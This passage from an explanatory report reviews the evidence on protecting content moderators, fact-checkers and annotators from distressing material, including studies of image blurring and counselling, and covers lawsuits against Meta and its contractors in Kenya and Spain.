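In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) ran the largest controlled test. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk to act as moderators and decide whether each of 32 images broke Facebook's rules. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing content such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images involuntarily came to mind.

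In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to normal, grey or blurred images. In the second, 365 people chose one format for the whole task. About 70% chose normal images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately.

| | Study 1: assigned a format | Study 2: chose a format |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 normal, 104 grey, 102 blurred | 255 normal, 59 grey, 51 blurred |
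| Change in mood | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Change in anxiety | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Number of intrusive memories | 13% more with grey and 42% more with blur than with normal images, neither significant | Average of 9.2 with normal images and 8.8 with grey or blurred ones, not significant |
| Distress caused by those memories | No significant difference | Higher among people who chose grey or blurred images |

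Mood worsened and anxiety rose whatever the format. The first study was large enough to detect a small-to-medium benefit, so it is fairly good evidence that fixed blur and greyscale have little immediate effect on mood or anxiety. The result for intrusive memories is much less precise. The plausible effects of blurring range from reducing their number by 6% to more than doubling it.

One possible reason for the lack of benefit is that people fill in what they cannot see. Participants with blurred images reported putting "a lot" of effort into imagining the missing details. But in the first study the researchers did not ask participants with normal images a comparable question, so they could not test whether imagination explained the results.

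The extra distress in the second study probably reflects who chose the modified images. People who dislike gore had more reason to choose grey or blurred images, and they would probably have found their memories of the images more distressing in any format. The modified images could still have helped, since these people might have felt even worse after seeing normal ones.

### Why earlier studies looked more promising

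Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurring on working moderators at Google, where they also worked. Moderators reviewed normal images for two weeks, then either grey images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two weeks. Greyscale increased positive feelings such as enthusiasm, but neither technique changed negative feelings such as fear.

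Lewitzka and colleagues describe the effect of blurring in that experiment inconsistently. They write twice that it reduced positive feelings and once that it increased them. The reported increase is almost certainly a slip, because Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's own abstract describes full blur as "challenging to reviewers", and a 2020 paper on adjustable blur also reports that it irritated them.

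The benefit of greyscale may be partly an expectancy effect, in which people feel better, or say they do, because they expect a treatment to help. Google's moderators had already worked with normal images, so they knew what had changed and could guess why. By contrast, each person in the first study by Lewitzka and colleagues saw only one format and did not know the others existed. Google's before-and-after design also cannot separate the effect of greyscale from the effects of anything else that changed during those weeks, such as the material in the queue.

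In the second study by Lewitzka and colleagues, two-thirds of the people who chose greyscale said it had made the images less upsetting, yet their mood and anxiety had worsened about as much as other participants'. A company that only asks moderators whether they like a tool could easily conclude that it works when it doesn't.

### Letting moderators control the blur

Moderators may benefit more if they can adjust the blur on each image. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared normal images with five blurred designs. Two had a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. The other three started with a strong blur, which workers could reduce with a slider in one design, remove from small areas by clicking in another, and lift temporarily from part of the image by moving the mouse over it in the third. Each Mechanical Turk worker judged nine images: three sexual, three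 violent and three harmless.

Fixed blur lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points at the medium level and 26.9 points at the strong level, compared with normal images. With the adjustable designs, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly from those with normal images.

The emotional results were mixed. Workers with the slider reported more positive feelings than those with normal images. Of the workers who used the mouse-over design, 18% agreed that the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw normal images. The figure was 51% for workers who clicked to reveal the image, perhaps because it took so many clicks to reveal enough of it. None of the designs significantly changed workers' comfort or negative feelings.

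These benefits are far from certain. Judging from the published percentages, Das and colleagues tested each design on only about 30 to 40 people. They also compared the groups on many measures, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. The exhaustion ratings came from people who had seen nine pictures and were then asked to imagine doing the job all day.

Paid online participants are a limited substitute for moderators. Only about 6% of those in the two 2026 studies had any moderation experience, and some of them may have dealt only with spam. Participants saw 32 still images in one sitting, with no videos, quotas or shift the next day. They may resemble new recruits, but people who have moderated for years could react differently. A technique that has no effect in half an hour could still help over a year if it slows the build-up of distress, though neither experiment gives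 any reason to expect that.

### Softening hateful text

Reviewers of misinformation mostly read text, which they cannot usefully blur. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead covers the name of the group under attack and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In the full version, moderators can click to see the original.

Eighty Korean speakers, 11 of whom had been moderators, judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20: one saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw milder wording, and one used the full system. The other three groups rated the hateful comments as less severe than the first group did. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, between 75% and 80%, and the groups with milder wording found slightly more of the hate speech.

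However, no group felt measurably better. In every group, fatigue rose and the balance of positive over negative feelings fell by between 8 and 11 points on a scale from −24 to 24. Both changes were smallest when the system only hid the target, but groups of 20 were too small to tell whether this was due to chance. In interviews, participants still described the system as a buffer, and some thought it had kept them from starting to see the comments' prejudices as normal. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions had changed.

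The technique would be harder to use on misinformation, because changing the wording can change the claim. A fact-checker investigating a rumour that a religious minority has poisoned a well needs to know which minority and which well. Covering the slurs around the claim would interfere less with the fact-checker's work.

### Pleasant images during breaks

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether pleasant pictures and videos counteract the effect of unpleasant material. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures did little good, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the worse they felt. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports one crowdsourcing experiment and two controlled studies of six techniques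 for video. Inserting positive videos between the others significantly reduced negative emotions, as did making the footage look like a cartoon.

The difference could come from the material, the participants or both. People who are new to upsetting videos may recover quickly with a distraction, whereas an experienced moderator's distress may have been building for years. Cartoon filters would also be risky for fact-checkers, who often need a shop sign or the shape of a hill to work out where somebody filmed a video.

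### Counselling and coping

Many employers offer moderators counselling or other wellbeing services. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, 159 moderators reported whether they had used theirs. The 109 who had done so at least occasionally had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than the 50 who never had, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. An earlier survey by the same research group found no significant link between using such services and secondary trauma, general distress or wellbeing.

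These comparisons could make counselling look better or worse than it is. People who are struggling have more reason to seek help, which would hide a benefit, but people who are coping well may find it easier to take an hour away from the queue, which would exaggerate one. When asked directly, 40% of the moderators thought the service had improved their mental health, and 61% said it made them feel valued or heard. Feeling valued may help keep people in the job, even if their symptoms stay the same.

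Trusting the service seemed to matter more than using it. The 49 moderators who worried at least somewhat about confidentiality scored worse on distress, secondary trauma and wellbeing. Moderators who fear that a counsellor will report to their manager may attend but say little. Or distress may make people more suspicious of their employer. Spence and DeMarco recommend clearer promises of privacy and a way to use the service anonymously, which would be sensible under either explanation.

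The survey also asked moderators how they cope with stress. Those who tackled problems directly, for example by planning what to do, scored better on all three measures, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or drinking, scored worse. The paper is inconsistent about emotion-focused coping, such as seeking comfort from friends, which it links to lower distress in one passage and higher distress in another. Spence and DeMarco suggest training moderators in problem-solving. But distress can itself make planning harder and drinking more tempting, so moderators who are taught to cope differently may not score as well as those who already do.

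### Resilience training

The outsourcing company TaskUs trains its moderators to handle stress before they show signs of illness. Licensed professionals and coaches run the sessions during paid working time, and 80% to 90% of moderators attend. They use games, role play and discussion to practise skills such as calming the nervous system and changing how they talk to themselves.

Savio and colleagues surveyed moderators in this programme four times from May 2022 to November 2023. They grouped the answers by how long each person had been in the job. The table shows the averages for the 131 people, out of 311, who had a third set of scores.

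| Measure and range | First 3 months in the job | After 11 to 16 months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 20.2 | 21.2 | Not significant |
| Burnout (10–50) | 16.9 | 18.0 | Slightly worse |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.7 | 34.9 | Slightly worse |
| Satisfaction from helping others (10–50) | 45.2 | 43.6 | Slightly worse |

Savio and colleagues see the steady level of secondary traumatic stress as a sign that the programme protects people. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group, so stress might have stayed just as steady in moderators without the training. Resilience, which the programme was designed to build, fell slightly. The measured changes were all small, though a complete set of scores might have shown larger ones.

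The researchers use earlier studies of distressed moderators instead of a comparison group. Those moderators worked elsewhere and answered different questionnaires, whereas the moderators in this study work for TaskUs, which screens applicants for psychological risk. All six authors also worked for TaskUs, which runs the programme, but they did not deliver the training.

Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to deny some moderators the training for the sake of an experiment. They suggest comparing different programmes, or different amounts of the same one. A company could also introduce a new version at different sites in a random order. Researchers could then compare moderators who had started the new version with those still waiting, who would keep the existing support until they received it too.

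### Limits on exposure and rotation

The most direct way to protect reviewers is to reduce how much harmful material they see. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, daily exposure was associated with much higher distress than weekly or monthly exposure, so a company might do the most good by making sure that nobody sees the worst content every day. For example, five moderators could each review the most violent queue one day a week instead of leaving it to one person. However, this would not reduce total exposure, and five people would see the violence instead of one.

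Spence and DeMarco recommend rotation and compulsory breaks, but they did not test either. It is also unclear how many hours are safe, since Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and daily hours of exposure to distressing content. They call for trials of changes to the work itself, including software that adjusts the pace of tasks.

Rotation between subjects could also help people who review misinformation. Each reviewer would see the same rumour less often, which might limit the effect of repetition on their beliefs. But more reviewers would see it at least once, and they would have less time to learn the facts about each subject. No experiment has compared these effects.

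### Safeguards for annotators

Researchers who build datasets have written more specific guidance. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022), which covers misinformation among other kinds of harmful text, recommends telling annotators about the risks before work starts, checking on them regularly, giving them an anonymous way to raise problems and providing psychological support. Engineers can test their software on dummy text to avoid reading the real posts.

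Kirk and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of labels a project needs. One way is active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from and people label only those. These are often borderline cases, so the remaining work may be harder.

*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on replying to hate speech, repeats precautions that Vidgen and others proposed in 2019. Researchers should explain the social purpose of the work, limit it to three hours a day, schedule regular breaks and hold meetings where annotators can mention distress. The survey calls such precautions "enough" to protect annotators' mental health, but it gives no evidence that they helped anyone who followed them, and the three-hour limit is only a cautious rule of thumb.

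For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), researchers warned participants about the content three times before they agreed to take part. Each round took under 30 minutes, and people who left early were still paid for the work they had done. Such care may be unusual, or researchers may not report it. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two works that mentioned emotional support for annotators.

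*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* describes one of the fuller sets of safeguards. Annotators received wellbeing training, chose their own hours, could mix the work with harmless tasks and could withdraw entirely, which some did. The researchers tracked wellbeing with a survey, but it cannot show how much the safeguards helped because all the annotators had them.

Letting reviewers skip items protects them only partly. An annotator quoted in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* pointed out that just being asked to consider a task can be upsetting, even if people can then refuse it. Skipping also reduces the income of crowd workers who are paid per item. The annotators in the toxicity project avoided this because they earned the same hourly rate whatever they skipped.

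Skipping also affects the labels. If Muslim annotators are the most likely to skip conspiracy theories about Muslims, the dataset loses labels from the people best able to recognise the theories' allusions. Developers should record skipped items and find other willing annotators from the same group, rather than treating the gaps as random.

### Whether automatic filtering spares people the worst

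Filtering can reduce the total amount of harmful content moderators see but increase the amount each one sees. Suppose ten moderators split 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them graphic, so that each reviews 1,000 posts, including ten graphic ones. A new classifier then removes 60 of the graphic posts and approves 8,940 harmless ones, leaving 1,000 posts to review, 40 of them graphic. If the company keeps the workload at 1,000 posts per person, a single moderator reviews them all and sees 40 graphic posts a day instead of ten.

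| | Posts per moderator | Graphic posts per moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier, ten moderators | 1,000 | 10 |
| After it, ten moderators | 100 | 4 |
| After it, one moderator | 1,000 | 40 |

If the company keeps all ten moderators, everyone is better off. If it keeps only one, total exposure still falls by 60%, but that moderator sees four times as much graphic content as before, and the graphic share of the queue rises from 1% to 4%. The effect on moderators therefore depends on staffing as well as the classifier.

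Published figures rarely allow this calculation. According to Park and colleagues, X reported in 2024 that automated systems alone had handled only 0.25% of more than two million hate posts it removed, with people involved in the rest. This suggests that automation spared moderators little of the hate speech X removed at the time, but we can't tell from it how many such posts each moderator saw. Today's systems can do much more, and Meta plans to leave people mainly the hardest decisions, which may or may not also be the most distressing. Software can easily remove a video that obviously shows a beheading, but a person may have to study a video of a shooting to decide whether it is news or propaganda.

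None of the studies of moderators' health measured exposure per person before and after a company introduced new filters. Spence and DeMarco consider filtering of limited help because people still have to review what it flags, but they did not measure this either. Platforms could do much to settle whether filters reduce exposure by publishing how many harmful posts each reviewer sees in a shift, and for how long.

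For misinformation, filtering may spare reviewers more tedium than shock. If software catches copies of the debunked Lowfield post, for example, nobody has to read the same caption 50 times. This might also relieve some of the frustration fact-checkers feel when old falsehoods return.

### How strong the evidence is for each measure

The grades below show how well the studies support each finding, not how useful the measure might be. A "moderate" grade requires a reasonably large randomised experiment. A "weak" grade covers small or conflicting experiments, and studies without a proper comparison group.

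| Measure | Strength of evidence | Likely use for people who review misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | Moderate evidence of a benefit for beliefs, over minutes | Direct |
| Fixed blur and greyscale | Moderate evidence of no immediate benefit; weak evidence that greyscale improves working moderators' mood | Only for graphic images |
| Adjustable blur | Weak evidence of a benefit | Only for graphic images |
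| Softened wording | Weak evidence of no benefit for mood or fatigue | Hateful claims, if the meaning survives |
| Pleasant images or videos in breaks | Weak and conflicting | Possible for upsetting material |
| Counselling | Weak evidence of less secondary trauma | Possible, if people trust it |
| Training in coping or resilience | Weak; no proof that it prevents harm | Possible, especially against burnout |
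| Daily limits and rotation | Weak, from surveys of exposure only | Possible for both distress and beliefs |
| Informed consent and the right to skip | No test of the effect on distress | Wherever content may upset people |
| Automatic filtering | No measurement of exposure per reviewer | Fewer repeats of known claims |

Some measures are worth adopting now, even if the evidence for them is graded low. Reviewers are entitled to know what the job involves and to refuse material they cannot bear, even if no trial shows that this lowers their distress scores. Resilience training, by contrast, takes up paid time and is justified only if it works, so companies that rely on it should be willing to test it against an alternative.

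## Harassment, outsourced work and legal claims

Reviewers also face risks that have little to do with a post's content. The person who wrote the post may retaliate against them, and their employer may dismiss them, overlook an illness or forbid them to talk about the work. These risks can affect people who check dull false claims as well as people who watch violence, although most of the workers now in court handled violent or sexual material.

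### Harassment and the reviewer's name

Fact-checkers attract abuse because they publish their verdicts. Roberts and Koliska interviewed fact-checkers in 2020 and 2021, and some described attacks from the public and politicians. Spence and DeMarco, summarising earlier studies, describe harassment and abuse as common among volunteers who moderate communities on sites such as Twitch and Reddit. Neither source gives a rate, so they can't show which group is at greater risk.

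The abuse can include death threats. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes the case of Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher who received them on Facebook after writing a report on violence by all sides in Ethiopia's Tigray conflict. Tekle was not a fact-checker but was in a similar position, as a named person publishing evidence that one side would rather not see. Tekle and others are now suing Meta in Kenya, demanding among other things that it employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages.

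A byline on the Lowfield fact-check would let readers look up the author's record and complain about mistakes. It would also give the person who posted the photograph a name to search for. A news organisation can publish under its own name instead, though this offers little protection if only two people work there.

Pseudonyms make contributors to Community Notes harder to find, but X publishes their notes as open data. Someone who has written 30 notes about Lowfield's water, schools and council is much easier to identify. Flagging is safer than writing notes because the author of a post doesn't normally learn who flagged it, although the platform does. The same secrecy protects organised groups, who can use false flags to harass people.

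Paid moderators act in the platform's name, so an angry user rarely knows which moderator to blame. Many moderators still hide their identities when they talk about the job. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) changes one moderator's name for his safety, and some claimants in a 2026 Kenyan lawsuit use code names.

### From platform to contractor to worker

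A platform often pays a contractor, which hires the moderators. Hellerstein describes Sama, a San Francisco company with a hub in Nairobi, as the middleman that provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. In Barcelona, Meta used CCC Barcelona Digital Services, part of the Canadian group Telus International. According to Ara, reports in 2018 that Facebook would open an office in the city were wrong, because it had hired this subcontractor instead.

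*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) calls Sama a pioneer of "impact sourcing", the practice of hiring disadvantaged people at outsourcing centres to reduce poverty and create secure jobs. But the security of those jobs depends on the client's contract. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes the effects of Meta ending a contract with Sama, and reports that outsourcing contracts are getting shorter and margins thinner. Telus reportedly learned on 1 April 2025 that Meta was leaving Barcelona, and the news surprised its managers too.

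This arrangement weakens the incentive to protect workers' health, because a contractor that may lose its client next year saves little by preventing an illness that would appear the year after. Workers who fear losing their jobs also have reason to keep quiet about symptoms. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a former moderator in Nairobi describes spending months at a time "on the bench", with no stable income and no idea when work would resume.

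Targets add to the pressure on reviewers and may also affect their labels. Juzgado de lo Social nº 28 de Barcelona's *Sentencia Nº 13/2024* (2024), a labour court's judgment on one moderator's illness, draws on a 2022 report by the European Union's workplace safety agency. Companies commonly score reviewers on speed, accuracy and the number of items they complete, and many rank them. According to the judgment's summary of that report, people who work under such monitoring while viewing abusive content become less accurate. A contractor that pushes for more decisions per hour may therefore be supplying the platform with worse training data.

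Confidentiality terms can hide these problems. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes court papers that former Sama workers filed. The papers include an exit form that bars workers from disclosing anything about the company or their work for five years, and an instruction to refer journalists' questions to a manager. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the material workers review may show strangers' homes and bodies. But terms that also cover working conditions make it harder for applicants to learn what the job involves and for researchers to find out how it affects workers.

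### What different reviewers are owed

A moderator with an employment contract can usually expect wages, a reasonably safe workplace, sick pay and some protection against unfair dismissal. The contractor is responsible for these as the formal employer, and the central dispute in several of the lawsuits is whether the platform is responsible too.

Crowd workers are usually self-employed. They can claim the agreed price for work the client accepts, but if labelling hateful conspiracy theories makes them ill, they generally have no employer who must assess the risk or pay them while they recover. Any further protection depends mostly on the client. A university's ethics rules, for example, may require warnings and a right to withdraw.

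Users who flag posts or rate notes get no pay and have little to claim beyond what the platform's terms promise.

### The American settlement and the Kenyan cases

The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'* reports that Facebook settled in 2020 with moderators in the United States who had accused it of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The settlement does not establish that the work made anyone ill, because Facebook may have feared losing or may only have wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

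Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya in May 2022. His complaints include irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting (Mersie, 2022). He wants compensation, an independent human rights audit, and outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's employees.

In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi moderation hub, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. That March, a group of 183 to 187 people, depending on the report, sued over the dismissals. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

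Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it was based elsewhere and did not employ the moderators. According to Nothias, a judge refused to drop Meta from Motaung's case in February 2023, partly because the company earns advertising revenue in Kenya. In the larger case, a judge held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked on Facebook's software. AP reported in September 2024 that Meta had lost its appeal. These rulings settle whom the moderators can sue and where, but not whether the work harmed them.

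The court also ordered Facebook in June 2023 to provide medical, psychiatric and psychological care while the larger case continued. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 a judge refused to hold Meta in contempt over moderators' unpaid wages because the company had not "deliberately and contemptuously" breached a court order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). The ruling did not settle what Meta ultimately owes the moderators.

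According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, the claimants have filed medical evidence from the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya, who examined 140 of them and found that many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression a year after leaving. A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a screening questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence of the cause, because these people had chosen to join a lawsuit and had lost their jobs, and some were migrants far from home. Nor can the findings be used to estimate how common such illness is among moderators who did not sue.

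Other parts of the case are so far supported only by the claimants' accounts. One moderator said that nobody gave any warning at the interview, and that a video on the first day showed militants making five men dig their own graves before killing them, Muthoni reports. The moderators say Kenyan pay was about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 elsewhere. Some of the migrants want the court to declare their recruitment human trafficking for forced labour, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say that professionals looked after moderators' mental health.

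The migrants are asking for Sh140 million each. For all 185 people News Central counted, that would total the Sh25.9 billion it reports, or about $200 million. AP gave a figure of $1.6 billion.

Progress has been slow. The court postponed rulings it had expected to give in February 2026, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). In April it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to face cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court had combined Motaung's case with the larger one but had not yet set a date for the main hearing. In November, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, still described Meta's responsibility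 for the workers as an open question.

In a separate claim, which Muthoni reported in August 2026, thirty former Sama workers accuse Sama and Meta of exploitation and want the court to cancel their confidentiality agreements. Reports call them moderators, but the lead claimant describes annotation work, which involved classifying, transcribing and labelling images, audio and video, including footage from Meta's smart glasses. The claimant expected different work and says that everything on the screen on the first day was sexual. Others describe longer shifts.

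The group alleges that Sama made them redundant after details of the project leaked. The loss of Meta's contract is another possible explanation, though the leak may have contributed to that loss. They want Sh3.6 billion in total, or Sh100 million each, but 30 people at that rate would receive Sh3 billion. These are still allegations, although the documents attached to the claim may support some of them.

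### The Spanish cases

The clearest judicial finding about a moderator's health comes from Barcelona, in the case of a man who started work at CCC in September 2018. He later moved to a "high priority" queue of beheadings, torture and suicides, where he had to watch each scene in full several times to be sure he had applied the right policy. In May 2019 he went on sick leave with panic attacks, disturbed sleep and an intense fear of death, and he stayed on leave for 21 months.

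Spain's social security institute decided in June 2022 that the illness counted as a work accident. CCC sued to have it reclassified as an ordinary illness. It had told labour inspectors that the high-priority work was voluntary, that only 5% of content was "sensitive" and that psychologists were available at all hours. But CCC had identified a psychological risk in the job in its own risk assessments, the first from February 2019. CCC tested the man's language skills, logic and knowledge of Portuguese politics before hiring him, but never offered him health monitoring.

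In January 2024 a Spanish court upheld the institute's decision entitling the Facebook moderator to extra compensation for sick leave, according to Reuters' *Spanish court rules Facebook moderator suffered work-related mental trauma* (2024). Under Spanish law, an illness that is not on the official list of occupational diseases counts as a work accident only if work was its sole cause. The judge reasoned that the material he reviewed could trigger a disorder like his, that nothing on record outside work explained his, and that even the company's claim named no other cause. Telus said it would appeal.

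*Síndrome de burnout de moderador de contenidos en línea* (Igartua Miró, 2024), a commentary by a law professor, treats the illness as burnout, although panic and fear of death go well beyond the usual meaning of that word. The judgment establishes to a legal standard what caused one man's illness, but not how often moderation has this effect. Someone who reviews nonviolent false claims, such as those about water bills, would also struggle to use it as a precedent, because the judge reasoned from the violence of the material.

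Pay and dismissal claims depend much less on the content being reviewed. ElNacional.cat reported that another Barcelona judge found the same contractor had discriminated by origin, paying some moderators up to 20% more for work in languages such as French or Dutch than those doing the same work in Spanish or Catalan. The same reasoning would apply to a team reviewing election rumours.

Two larger disputes followed. Catalan News (2025) reported in July that 344 moderators had filed complaints of severe psychological injury and were seeking up to €100,000 each. These are allegations, and the January 2024 ruling cannot prove them because the moderators' histories and exposure differ.

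The second dispute concerns the 2,062 people whom Telus laid off in 2025 after Meta ended the contract. The main unions had agreed to the redundancy terms, but a smaller union, FIST, asked a court on 15 September 2026 to cancel the layoffs and have the staff rehired. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports FIST's argument that the companies were retaliating, since more than half of those affected had begun legal action over pay. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the reasons were economic. The timing is consistent with both retaliation and a client cutting costs, so FIST would need evidence of motive to show retaliation. The court gave no date for its decision.

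### Whether moderators knew they were training AI

Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports another complaint, that moderators spent years looking at the worst of social media without anyone telling them their decisions were also used to train AI.

Moderators' decisions became training data, a practice Meta has described on its website since 2022. But a web page is a worse way to inform applicants than telling them at the interview, and a moderator who knew that software learned from the work might still not have known that the aim was to need fewer moderators. According to the Barcelona judgment, the Telus group's website listed AI among its measures to protect staff wellbeing, while noting that it could not yet replace people.

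It is harder to show that these workers trained their own replacements. Meta is moving to "AI-first enforcement", and WeeTracker describes large technology companies relying less on human moderators as automation gets cheaper. But Meta could have ended a contract because it had changed its rules, found a cheaper supplier or wanted to avoid litigation. Settling the question would require Meta to disclose which decisions trained which models, and which queues those models then took over.

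Consent might not have changed the outcome. Employers usually own the work their staff produce, and a person who needs the job may sign whatever terms come with it. Still, someone who knew that the job might end once a model could do it could ask for higher pay, a longer contract or retraining. A company might say nothing to avoid such requests, or because it fears that people will label carelessly if they expect to lose their jobs as a result of the labels.

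Annotators at least know that they are producing data, so they are better off than moderators in this respect. But that is not enough if they don't know what kind of data it is, as the claim by the 30 Kenyan workers shows. Users who flag a rumour probably know the least. Few would guess that their reports may train a classifier, and because they have no wage or contract, the platform has no occasion to tell them.
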